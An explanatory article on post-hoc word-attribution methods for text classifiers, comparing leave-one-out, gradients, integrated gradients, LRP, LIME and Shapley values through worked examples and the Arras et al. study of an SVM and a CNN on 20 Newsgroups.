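# Highlighting influential words to explain text classifiers, and what the highlights show about the evidence a model uses

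## Text classifiers, word scores and function words

A text classifier is a program that assigns documents to categories, such as spam or not spam for messages, positive or negative for film reviews, and politics or sport for news stories. Most classifiers learn the task from examples, which produces a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. Word attribution is an attempt to explain the classifier's output afterwards by giving each word of a document a score for how much it contributed to that output, by some stated definition of contribution. Software then colours the words by their scores, and the coloured text is called a heatmap. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation because the method is applied to a classifier that has already finished training and leaves it unchanged.

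Here is an invented post of the kind that people used to send to sci.space, an internet discussion group (a "newsgroup") about space travel:

> The first days of the flight are the worst. Most of the crew felt sick in orbit, and NASA has no cure for it.

Suppose that two classifiers both put this post in sci.space, correctly, and that a method marks in bold the words that counted most. For one classifier the result is:

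> The first days of the **flight** are the worst. Most of the crew felt sick in **orbit**, and **NASA** has no cure for it.

And for the other:

> **The** first days **of** **the** flight are **the** worst. Most **of** **the** crew felt sick in orbit, and NASA has no cure for it.

Highlighted words alone don't show which of two classifiers to trust. Most readers will trust the one with "flight", "orbit" and "NASA" highlighted, and suspect the one with function words highlighted of being right by luck. But a method that coloured topical nouns whatever the classifier did would also highlight the first set of words, and highlighted function words might accurately describe a classifier that works well. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) reports a real example, in which two classifiers of nearly equal accuracy were applied to the same sci.space post. One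 heatmap concentrated on topical words, while the other gave strong scores to "the", "is" and "of".

### What a classifier learns, and from what

Text classifiers are usually trained on documents that each have a label. A popular dataset for topic classification is 20 Newsgroups, which contains about 18,000 posts from twenty discussion groups, each labelled with the group it appeared in. Nobody has marked which words make a post belong to its group. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels as well as possible, so the classifier can use any regularity in the wording that improves the match, whether or not it is related to the topic.

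*Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a tutorial for the programming library scikit-learn, trains a linear classifier on 2,034 posts from four of the groups and lists the words with the largest average effect for each group. For sci.space they are "space", "nasa", "orbit", "moon" and "access". For the atheism group they are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". The California Institute of Technology has no special connection with atheism, but "caltech" is on the list because replies quoted the e-mail address of a frequent poster named Keith, who wrote from a Caltech account. "Caltech" is therefore a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no stable connection with the category.

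The tutorial's developers then stripped out headers, signatures and quoted replies and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell, which they take as a sign that the earlier figures were too high. The top words for atheism became "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post" ("don" is probably what remains of "don't" after the software splits it at the apostrophe). The retrained classifier had been learning something closer to the intended task, even though its list looks worse to a reader than the old one, which included "god" and "atheists". The developers had also removed common English words like "the" before training, so none could appear on either list, whereas Arras and colleagues left them in.

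### Two classifiers

The classifier that credited "the" and "of" was a linear SVM (support vector machine). Its input is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a post but not the order of the words. With raw counts, the most common words would outweigh the rest, so developers usually convert the counts to TFIDF values by multiplying each word's count in the post by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. Two occurrences of "orbit" then get a much higher value than two occurrences of "the". Arras and colleagues also rescaled each post's list of values to the same overall length, so that a long post did not get large values just because it was long.

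For each newsgroup the SVM computes a score

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the TFIDF values of the *n* words in the vocabulary, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights that training has found for that newsgroup, and *b* is a constant. The newsgroup with the highest score wins. Training looks for weights that put the newsgroup's posts on one side of a flat boundary and all other posts on the other side, with as wide a gap between them as possible.

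In a made-up example, a short post has the values 0.7 for "orbit", 0.7 for "sick" and 0.1 for "the". If the weights for sci.space are 2.0, −0.5 and 0.3, and the constant is −0.4, the score is 1.4 − 0.35 + 0.03 − 0.4 = 0.68. If the weights for the medical group, sci.med, are −1.0, 1.6 and 0.2 with the same constant, its score is −0.7 + 1.12 + 0.02 − 0.4 = 0.04, so the post goes to sci.space. "The" adds a small amount, 0.03, to the winning score. The real SVM had a vocabulary of 70,631 words and a separate set of weights for each of twenty groups, about 1.4 million weights in all, including weights for "the" and "of".

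The other classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), whose design goes back to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014). It represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers (300 here) that another program had already learned from 100 billion words of Google News. Words used in similar surroundings get similar lists, even when their meanings differ. Kim found, for example, that the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". Because the embeddings were learned separately, the CNN can have a useful list for a word that never occurred in the labelled posts, while the SVM has no weight for such a word and ignores it.

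The CNN then runs a set of filters along the post. A filter is a small pattern of weights that covers a few neighbouring words at a time and gives a number at every position for how well the words there match it. The network that Arras and colleagues compared with the SVM had 800 filters, each two words wide. The network sets negative values to zero, then keeps only each filter's largest value in the post and discards the other values and the position. For each newsgroup, a final linear layer multiplies these 800 values by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, much as the SVM does with its TFIDF values. A stretch of text that gives no filter its largest value therefore does not affect the score, whereas in the SVM every word with a nonzero weight raises or lowers it.

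### Scores for words

In the SVM, it seems natural to measure a word's contribution by multiplying its weight by its value. The CNN has no such ready-made product, so a method has to work backwards through the layers or test changes to the input. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that researchers have no agreed definition of "attribution", which is one reason why so many competing methods exist.

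Methods also differ in whether their scores have a sign. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), an earlier paper by Arras's group, compares two methods. One gives signed scores, so a word can count for a category (red in the heatmap) or against it (blue). The other gives scores that are never negative and show only how sensitive the output is to the word. Each explanation also concerns only one category. In the tiny post above, "sick" counts against sci.space and for sci.med, so a heatmap that doesn't name its category can mislead even if its scores are correct.

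A heatmap of one post is a local explanation. A dataset-wide explanation pools the word scores over many documents, as scikit-learn's lists do. The two can expose different problems. Someone who saw "caltech" highlighted in one heatmap might ignore it, but its place among the top five words for atheism is a reason to investigate. An average over thousands of posts, however, can hide a word that decided the classification of a single post.

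Function words, such as "the" and "of", are grammatical words with little topical meaning. They include articles, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs. Content words, such as "orbit" or "antibiotics", carry topical meaning. Linguists describe function words as a closed class, very frequent and light in meaning, though the boundary with content words is not always clear-cut, according to *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026). There is also no official list of them. According to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), a study of disputed authorship, Mosteller and Wallace used 70 function words in their classic analysis of the *Federalist Papers*, while other researchers take the 100 or 200 most frequent words of a collection. A claim that a classifier "relies on function words" therefore depends somewhat on which list is used.

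### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. The two qualities are unrelated, but they are easy to confuse in the example at the start. The heatmap with "orbit" and "NASA" is more plausible than the one with "the" and "of", but nobody can tell by looking whether it is more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that most research doesn't name which of the two it is evaluating, and they include a 2016 paper by Arras and colleagues among their examples.

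Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system. Its heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system will do better at their work because they learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the others, even though the heatmaps contain no information about which words the classifier used. The confusion matters most when someone acts on the explanation as if it gave the model's reasons. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of what the prediction is based on.

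From this they conclude that human opinion about the quality of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This rule seems right for the narrow question of faithfulness. It also means that highlighting "the" and "of" is not evidence against a method just because those words seem like odd choices.

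The SVM and the CNN each classified about 80 percent of the newsgroup test posts correctly, but that doesn't mean their heatmaps should be similar. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a related assumption behind part of the literature: models that make the same predictions must use the same reasoning, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. That assumption doesn't settle this case, because the two models may have been right about different posts. Even if they were right about the same ones, there is little reason to assume they reason alike, since the SVM adds up word counts and the CNN picks out its best-matching pairs of words.

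Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg stress, and there is more than one way to measure it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a post might contain "orbit" and "NASA", either of which would be enough for the classifier to choose sci.space, while a heatmap marks only "orbit". If every word except "orbit" is removed, the classifier's output stays the same, so the explanation scores well on a test of whether the marked words are sufficient. But the output also stays the same if only "orbit" is deleted, because "NASA" is still there, so the explanation scores poorly on a test of whether the marked words are necessary. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a faithfulness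 score has to justify the choice of measure for the use at hand.

### Three reasons for a highlighted "the"

A topic classifier's heatmap may highlight a function word for three reasons. The model may rely on the word even though the word has no stable connection with the topic, as the scikit-learn classifier relied on "caltech". The highlighting method may have wrongly marked the word as influential, as the imaginary system did with its random nouns. Or the word may carry real evidence that people overlook.

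Some research supports the possibility that function words are overlooked evidence. In *Little Words Can Make a Big Difference for Text Classification* (1995), Riloff objected to the standard practice of discarding function words before analysis. She counted how often expressions occurred in relevant texts, in one collection of news about terrorism and another about joint ventures between companies. Texts about terrorist attacks contained 46.1 percent of the occurrences of "casualties", but 84.7 percent of the occurrences of "no casualties" and similar phrases. She explained that military reports mention casualties too, but reports that there were none are much more typical of attacks on civilians. In the business collection, 82.8 percent of the texts that contained "venture" were relevant, compared with 100 percent of those in which "venture" was followed by a phrase with "between", which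 usually introduces the partners. Riloff thought that a person could hardly have predicted the effect of "no". However, the function words in her study were informative in combination with other words. An SVM that receives "no" and "casualties" as separate counts cannot use the phrase "no casualties" as evidence, so her results give weaker support for keeping "the" in a bag of words than they first appear to.

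Whether a function word is good evidence also depends on the categories. Authorship researchers value function words because their frequencies differ between writers and hold fairly steady when the topic changes, as *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) explains. That steadiness should make them poor evidence of topic. A highlighted "of" would be more plausible evidence if the task were to separate human writing from a chatbot's. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that only two of the fifty most frequent words in its human texts are content words, compared with eighteen of the fifty most frequent in ChatGPT's. Authorship can also affect topic classification. If a few prolific people write much of a newsgroup, their habits with "the" and "of" might help to identify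 the group within the dataset, just as Keith's address did, but those habits would be a spurious cue anywhere else.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, repeatedly update the numbers for each word using the words around it. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) finds that by the later layers of two such models, the numbers at the position of a function word are almost as informative about a document's topic as those at a noun. A highlight on "the" in a transformer may therefore reflect information from the surrounding words. This explanation doesn't apply to the SVM, because its value for "the" depends on the word's own count and on the rescaling of the post.

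To tell the reasons apart, a researcher has to ask whether the classifier's output depended on the word. If it didn't, the attribution method is at fault. For a linear SVM, mathematical analysis mostly settles this, since anyone can look up the word's weight. For a neural network, a researcher can delete the highlighted words and see whether the output changes. Another test is to modify a dataset so that the model must use known features, as Zhou and colleagues do, and then check whether the attribution methods find them. If the output did depend on the word, the researcher still has to find out whether the word's link with the category would hold in other data. Improving the attribution method can't answer that question. It requires an audit of the data, such as Riloff's counts or scikit-learn's second training run without the e-mail addresses.

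Comparing the highlights with passages that people have marked as evidence measures plausibility. It can show where a classifier and a person differ, but not which of them is mistaken. Experiments with readers test what people believe or do after seeing a heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system is a caution here, because its users would have scored well in such experiments.

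## How the main methods score words

For a linear classifier, most of the methods score a word by multiplying its weight by its value, *wᵢxᵢ*. In the made-up post, that gives "orbit" 1.4, "sick" −0.35 and "the" 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for sci.space. This takes very little computation. The classifier's constant isn't tied to any particular word, so some methods leave it out of the scores and others divide it among the words of the post, as Arras and colleagues did for their SVM.

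This product implicitly compares a word with its complete absence. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a version for linear models that compares each word with its average value in the data, *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − average of *xᵢ*). Suppose the average value of "the" is 0.15. Its score in the made-up post is then 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.015. The classifier is the same, but "the" now counts slightly against sci.space because its value in this post is below average. The choice of comparison matters a good deal for function words, since almost every post contains them and a post without any "the" is a strange baseline.

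The methods start to disagree when the effect of one word depends on which others are present. A small example is enough to show it. Suppose that a classifier's score for sci.space is

*f* = max(3 if "orbit" is present, 2 if "shuttle" is present)

and that an empty text scores 0. The text to explain contains both words, so it scores 3. This is roughly what a CNN's pooling step does when it keeps only a filter's largest value.

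### Leaving a word out

The most direct method is to delete a word, run the classifier again and take the fall in the class score:

score of word *i* = *f*(text) − *f*(text without word *i*)

Removing "orbit" lowers the example's score from 3 to 2, so "orbit" gets 1. Removing "shuttle" leaves the score at 3, so "shuttle" gets 0. A text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs of the classifier. The method works on any classifier because it uses only the outputs.

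The two scores total 1, although the words together raised the output from 0 to 3. The total is too low because either word can stand in for the other, as with "orbit" and "NASA" earlier. If "shuttle" were also worth 3, both words would get 0 and the heatmap would be blank. Phrases cause the opposite error. For example, a classifier might output 1 when both words of Riloff's "no casualties" are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the output by 1, so the scores total 2 for an output of 1.

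The method also assumes that the classifier's output on the shortened text is meaningful and that the deletion changed nothing else, but neither is guaranteed. Because the SVM rescales each post's values, deleting "orbit" from the made-up post raises the values of the other words, and the score falls by about 1.5 instead of 1.4. In the CNN, deleting a word puts its two neighbours side by side, giving the filters a new pair to match. Arras and colleagues deleted words by replacing their embeddings with zeros, which leaves the other words in place.

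### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes this for all inputs in one backward pass, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the text. But a word like "orbit" is either in the text or not, so it can't change by a tiny amount. The method instead varies the numbers in the word's embedding and relies on the odd assumption that this amounts to a small change to the word.

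In the example, let *o* and *s* be the amounts of "orbit" and "shuttle", each between 0 and 1, so that *f* = max(3*o*, 2*s*). At *o* = *s* = 1 the first term is larger, so *f* remains 3*o* under small changes to either amount, and the slope is 3 for "orbit" and 0 for "shuttle". The squared gradient method, which Arras and colleagues call sensitivity analysis, squares these slopes, giving 9 and 0. For a real word with a 300-number embedding, the method squares the slope for each number and adds up the 300 squares.

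Squared gradients add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point, so the 9 is not a share of the class score of 3. Arras and colleagues note that this measure has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for a category. In a linear classifier, a word's squared gradient is its squared weight, so it doesn't depend on how often the word occurs in the post.

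Squaring the gradient also removes its sign. In a sci.space post that Arras and colleagues examined, LRP marked "ride" as strong evidence against every category they tried except the motorcycle newsgroup, while the squared gradient gave it a faint positive highlight for the same categories. Signed heatmaps can mislead in another way, because their colours are commonly scaled to the largest score in each document, as Arras and colleagues did. A heatmap for a very weak class score can then look as vivid as one for a strong score.

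Multiplying the gradient by the input, *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, restores the sign and gives 1 × 3 = 3 for "orbit" and 1 × 0 = 0 for "shuttle". In a linear model, the result equals weight times value. In other models, the method assumes that the slope at the actual text stays the same down to zero, which is false when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with *f* = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). The output rises by 0.993 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but most of the rise comes early, and the slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives the feature a score of 0.034, even though it produced the whole output. The same error could occur with a text classifier that is already certain after a few mentions of "orbit".

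Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is a remedy for this. The user picks a baseline *x′*, such as an empty text, and the method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input *x*:

score of *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) d*α*

This recovers the full 0.993 for the function that levelled off. The scores always total *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), apart from numerical error. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass.

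On the line from the empty text to the example, both words are present in the same amount *α*. Since 3*α* is always larger than 2*α*, the slope is 3 for "orbit" and 0 for "shuttle" throughout, and the scores are 3 and 0. If the baseline is instead a text that contains only "shuttle", the output stays at 2 until 3*o* exceeds 2, at *o* = ⅔, and then rises with slope 3 over the last third of the path. "Orbit" gets 3 × ⅓ = 1, and "shuttle", which doesn't change, gets 0, the same scores as from leaving out each word in turn. Changing only the baseline therefore lowers the score for "orbit" from 3 to 1.

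### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output of a network and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides those amounts among the next layer, and so on down to the words. The amount that a unit holds is its relevance, *R*. The conservation rule requires every layer to hold the same total:

sum of *R* over the inputs = … = sum of *R* over any layer = *f*(*x*)

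Between ordinary layers, LRP uses a weighted redistribution rule. If unit *j* took its value from *n* units below it, then unit *i* receives

*R*(*i* ← *j*) = *zᵢⱼ* / (sum of *z* over all units that feed *j*) × *Rⱼ*, with *zᵢⱼ* = *xᵢwᵢⱼ* + *bⱼ*/*n*

Here *xᵢwᵢⱼ* is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j* in the forward pass, and *bⱼ*/*n* is an equal share of *j*'s constant. Suppose two units contributed 5 and −1 to a third unit, which has a relevance of 2. Their contributions total 4, so they receive 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 and −1/4 × 2 = −0.5, which add up to the original 2. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each. If the contributions nearly cancel, the fractions become very large. For example, 5 and −4.99 total 0.01, so the relevance would be multiplied by 500 and −499. Arras and colleagues therefore add a stabilising term of 0.01, with the same sign as the total, to the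 denominator, and spread the same amount evenly over the numerators so that no relevance is lost.

At a max-pooling layer, LRP uses a winner-take-all rule, which gives all of the relevance to the unit with the largest value. In the example, "orbit" has the largest value, so it gets 3 and "shuttle" gets 0. In the real CNN, a last step adds up the relevance of each word's 300 embedding numbers.

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. It assumes that its designers' rules for dividing credit fairly describe how the network arrived at the score. Winner-take-all accurately describes the route the score took through the network on this text, but it doesn't show that "shuttle" would have kept the score at 2 if "orbit" had been missing. It can also shift credit abruptly. If the value of "shuttle" rose from 2.9 to 3.1, the class score would rise by just 0.1, but LRP would move the entire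 score from "orbit" to "shuttle".

LRP and gradient times input both give 3 and 0. Sarpong and Commey report a proof that the two methods always agree in networks whose only nonlinear step is setting negative values to zero, provided that the units have no constants and every layer uses the weighted rule with a stabiliser. Arras's CNN does have constants, and the formula gives each input an equal share of them, so a word with no effect on the output can still receive a little relevance.

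### LIME

LIME treats the classifier as a sealed box and fits a simple linear model to its behaviour around one text. In its simplest form, it would run the example on all four subsets of the two words. The scores are 0 for the empty text, 3 for "orbit" alone, 2 for "shuttle" alone and 3 for both. Each word is present in exactly two of the four, so the best-fitting linear weight for a word is the average score with it minus the average score without it:

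"orbit": (3 + 3)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = 3 − 1 = 2

"shuttle": (2 + 3)/2 − (0 + 3)/2 = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1

The fitted constant is 0.5, so the linear model predicts 3.5 for the full text, where the true score is 3. It is also off by 0.5 on each of the other three subsets. No linear formula can match a maximum, and the highlighted text alone does not show this error.

A real text has far too many subsets of words to try them all, so LIME, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, samples them. It lists the distinct words in the text and makes thousands of copies, each keeping a random selection of those words. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the category. It weights each copy by exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original text and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls off, so copies that keep most of the words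 count for more. It then selects a small number of words, *K*, and fits a weighted linear model to them, using the coefficients as the word scores. Because LIME lists each distinct word once, all occurrences of "the" share one score, whereas for a CNN, gradients and LRP can score each occurrence separately.

The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the classifier. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by a large image network. They acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the text, and they suggest measuring the linear model's fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user.

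Deciding which copies count as close is harder, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls it a major complication of the method. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues built artificial data in which a different set of three features decided the label in each region. At one point in the data, LIME with its default sampling width picked out features that mattered across the whole dataset and missed the three that mattered locally. It found those three when the width was reduced to a tenth of the default.

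Random sampling also means that two runs on the same text can highlight different words. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and found that the selected words could vary between runs. For one post on cryptography, though, every run picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which they took as a sign of a credible model with relevant evidence. That seems generous, because a stable highlight can still point to a spurious cue. "Sternlight" looks like a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, which would make both words the same kind of cue as "keith" and "caltech".

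### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For text, the method adds words one at a time to an empty text and records how much each one raises the score. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. The example has two possible orders. If "orbit" comes first, it adds 3, and "shuttle" then adds 0. If "shuttle" comes first, it adds 2, and "orbit" then adds 1. The averages are (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for "orbit" and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for "shuttle". If the score for "shuttle" alone rose from 2.9 to 3.1, its Shapley value would rise from 1.45 to 1.6, without the jump that occurs in LRP.

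The general formula groups the orders by the set *S* of words that arrive before word *i*:

score of *i* = sum over all *S* without *i* of |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where |*S*| is the number of words in *S* and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those words are present. The appeal of the formula is that no other satisfies four conditions at once. The scores must total the difference between the full and the empty text. Words with interchangeable effects must get equal scores, and a word that never changes the output must get zero. Lastly, if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the scores must add up in the same way.

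Exact calculation takes up to 2ⁿ runs, which is a number with 121 digits for a post of 400 different words. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. A program can sample random orders instead, which gives the right answer on average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews this and other shortcuts and the assumptions behind each. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP framework includes several of them. Their method for maximum functions like the example needs a number of steps proportional to *n*² instead of *n* × 2ⁿ. Another method, Deep SHAP, passes approximate values backwards through a network, much as LRP passes relevance.

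Their best-known shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. A copy that keeps *k* of the *n* words gets the weight (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. The empty and full texts get infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly. In the example, the constant must then be 0 and the two word scores must total 3. The single-word texts, with true scores of 3 and 2, have equal weight, and the best fit is again 2 and 1. Lundberg and Lee prove that this method gives exact Shapley values if it uses every subset of the words, and that LIME's own weights generally don't.

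The unweighted fit matched the Shapley values above only because the example has two words. If a text has three words and any one of them is enough for a score of 3, each word has a Shapley value of 1 by symmetry. In the unweighted fit, the average score with a given word is 3 and the average without it is (0 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25, so each word gets 0.75 and the three values add up to only three quarters of the score.

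Shapley values also depend on what "absent" means. A method can replace the missing words with a fixed baseline or with words from other texts, regardless of which words remain, or it can average the classifier's output over all real texts that contain the remaining words. These two definitions give the same answer only if words occur independently, which they don't in real language. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if "NASA" is present and 0 otherwise, and that half of all texts contain both "NASA" and "orbit" while the other half contain neither. For a text with both words, the first definition gives "NASA" 0.5 and "orbit" 0 if the replacements come from random texts. The second gives each word 0.25, because either word alone implies that the output is 1, so "orbit" is highlighted even though the classifier ignores it. The first definition is therefore safer for auditing what a classifier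 uses, although it tests the classifier on unnatural texts.

### Several correct answers about one model

| Method | "orbit" | "shuttle" | Cost for *n* words | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a word out | 1 | 0 | *n* + 1 runs | Loss if only this word were missing |
| Squared gradient | 9 | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Steepness at this text |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Slope at this text, extended down to zero |
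| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 3 | 0 | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Average slope on the way from the baseline |
| LRP | 3 | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Share of the score, traced back through the layers |
| LIME, unweighted | 2 | 1 | Often thousands of runs | Average effect over sampled subsets |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | Up to 2ⁿ runs, fewer with sampling | Average effect over all orders |

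All of these rows are correct about *f*. The 0 from leaving out "shuttle" shows that the score would stay the same without the word. The 1 from Shapley or LIME is a better guide to whether the classifier has learned anything about shuttles, because a heatmap that left "shuttle" uncoloured would wrongly suggest that it hasn't.

Sarpong and Commey base their taxonomy of such methods on this point. They describe each method by up to five choices: how to define the model's output when a feature is absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference, which altered inputs count as nearby, and which quantity to conserve when working backward through a network. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods are based on the same choices. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks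 and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. By this standard, much of that disagreement is to be expected.

The principle is sound, but it could be used to excuse methods that fail whatever question we use them to answer. Sarpong and Commey themselves describe one, guided backpropagation, a gradient variant for image classifiers. It produces much the same picture after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. Since its output hardly depends on the model, we can't defend it as a way to answer a different question about the model.

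They also propose a checklist of what a study should report. Its first item, the exact output that the scores explain, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Arras and colleagues explain the CNN's raw class score, while LIME usually explains a probability, which depends on how the class scores compare. A word that raised all twenty class scores by the same amount would get a positive score from the first approach and zero from the second. "The" in the made-up post is close to such a word, since it adds 0.03 to the score for sci.space and 0.02 to the score for sci.med, and so favors sci.space by only 0.01.

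### Transformers and large language models

Transformers compute attention weights, which can serve as word scores without extra computation. At each position, these weights are never negative, add up to one and set how much each word contributes to the update at that position. Many researchers have used them as highlights. Critics objected that very different attention weights can lead to almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that attention may still be one plausible explanation, even if it is not the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyzes an attention-based model mathematically and concludes that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention weights alone. One reason to expect this is that a weight shows how much a position contributed, but not what information it contributed or whether later layers used that information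 for or against the category. Zhou and colleagues tested attention experimentally on texts in which they had planted articles such as "the" as evidence.

LRP's weighted rule works for sums with fixed weights, but in transformers, attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, and normalisation layers rescale the numbers at each position by an amount that depends on those numbers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that both operations need their own rules, and that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped a large part of each layer. As with the two words in "no casualties", each factor in a product contributes nothing without the other, so the method's designer has to choose how to split the credit.

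Much of the recent work builds on AttnLRP, a set of such rules that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a fast form of it, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient from a single backward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the rules to reduce false statements while a model that handles both images and text is generating its answer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to make LRP work on any architecture by applying it to the record of basic operations that neural-network software keeps for training. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that attributing relevance to the positions of words is essential, and that earlier versions of the rules don't do it.

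Language models split text into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, so "weightlessness" might become three pieces with three scores. If a method's scores add up to the output, summing the pieces' scores gives a sensible score for the word. An average or a maximum would give a different heatmap, and an average would make long words look less influential than a sum would. Many models also insert special tokens, such as markers for the beginning and end of a text, and BERT-type classifiers predict the category from the output at the opening marker's position. These markers can also receive scores, so a heatmap that shows only the real words can hide part of the total. Rescaling the remaining colours then makes the words look more influential than they were.

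A transformer has no obvious empty text to use as a baseline. A user can delete a token, replace it with a padding or mask token, or set its embedding to zeros, and the output may differ with each choice. Integrated gradients follows a path from a zero embedding to a real one, but most points on that path correspond to no token, so the model was never trained on them. Removing a word such as "orbit" may also leave a sentence ungrammatical, and the broken grammar may cause part of the change in output.

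Computation also limits the choice of method. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, leaving out each token in turn takes 2,001 runs of the model, while LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. But LRP and gradients need access to the model's internals, so outside users of closed models have to rely on methods that need only outputs. TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates Shapley values for language models by random sampling. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by calculating exact Shapley values for a substitute model, which predicts each token from the most similar stored examples. How well these values describe the language model depends on how closely the substitute matches it.

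*Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values with a fixed baseline to language models that assess financial texts, and names computational cost as a notable limitation. It also argues that the values are reliable because they satisfy conditions drawn from financial intuition. But agreement with intuition only makes the scores plausible, because a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly about finance should look wrong to an expert. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores the steps in AI agents' skills instead of individual words, and a single step can contain many words.

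Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models a largely open problem. Their literature search ended in early 2025 and missed most of the work on it, but the difficulties they list remain. The same prompt can produce different answers, and it is unclear whether the right unit is a token, a phrase or a document. Attribution is easier when a language model serves as a classifier, because its output can then be a single number, such as the probability it assigns to the word "space" as its answer. In principle, every method described here can explain that number.

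## A convolutional network and a support vector machine compared

Arras and colleagues explained only the CNN when they first applied LRP to text. They added the SVM in a longer study, released as a preprint in December 2016 and published in *PLOS ONE* in 2017. They concluded that the two classifiers are about equally accurate but that people can understand the CNN better. The claim about accuracy holds up well, but the claim about understanding rests on heatmaps of a single post, lists of top-scoring words and a numerical index. The study did not test any readers.

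### Training and accuracy

Arras and colleagues used a version of 20 Newsgroups that splits the posts by date, with 11,314 for training and 7,532 later ones for testing. They removed the headers by deleting everything above each post's first blank line. Signatures and quoted replies stayed in, including the kind of quotation from which the scikit-learn classifier learned the word "caltech". They removed punctuation and numbers but not stop words (common words, mostly function words, that many programs discard), and kept only the first 400 words of each post. They converted the text to lower case for the SVM but not for the CNN, so the CNN treats "Moon" and "moon" as different words.

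The SVM classified 80.10 percent of the test posts correctly, and the best CNN, which used two-word filters, classified 80.19 percent correctly, a difference of about seven posts. A CNN with one-word filters reached 79.79 percent, and one with three-word filters reached 79.75 percent. One-word filters can't detect word order, yet they did nearly as well as two-word filters, so phrases added little to the CNN's accuracy on this task.

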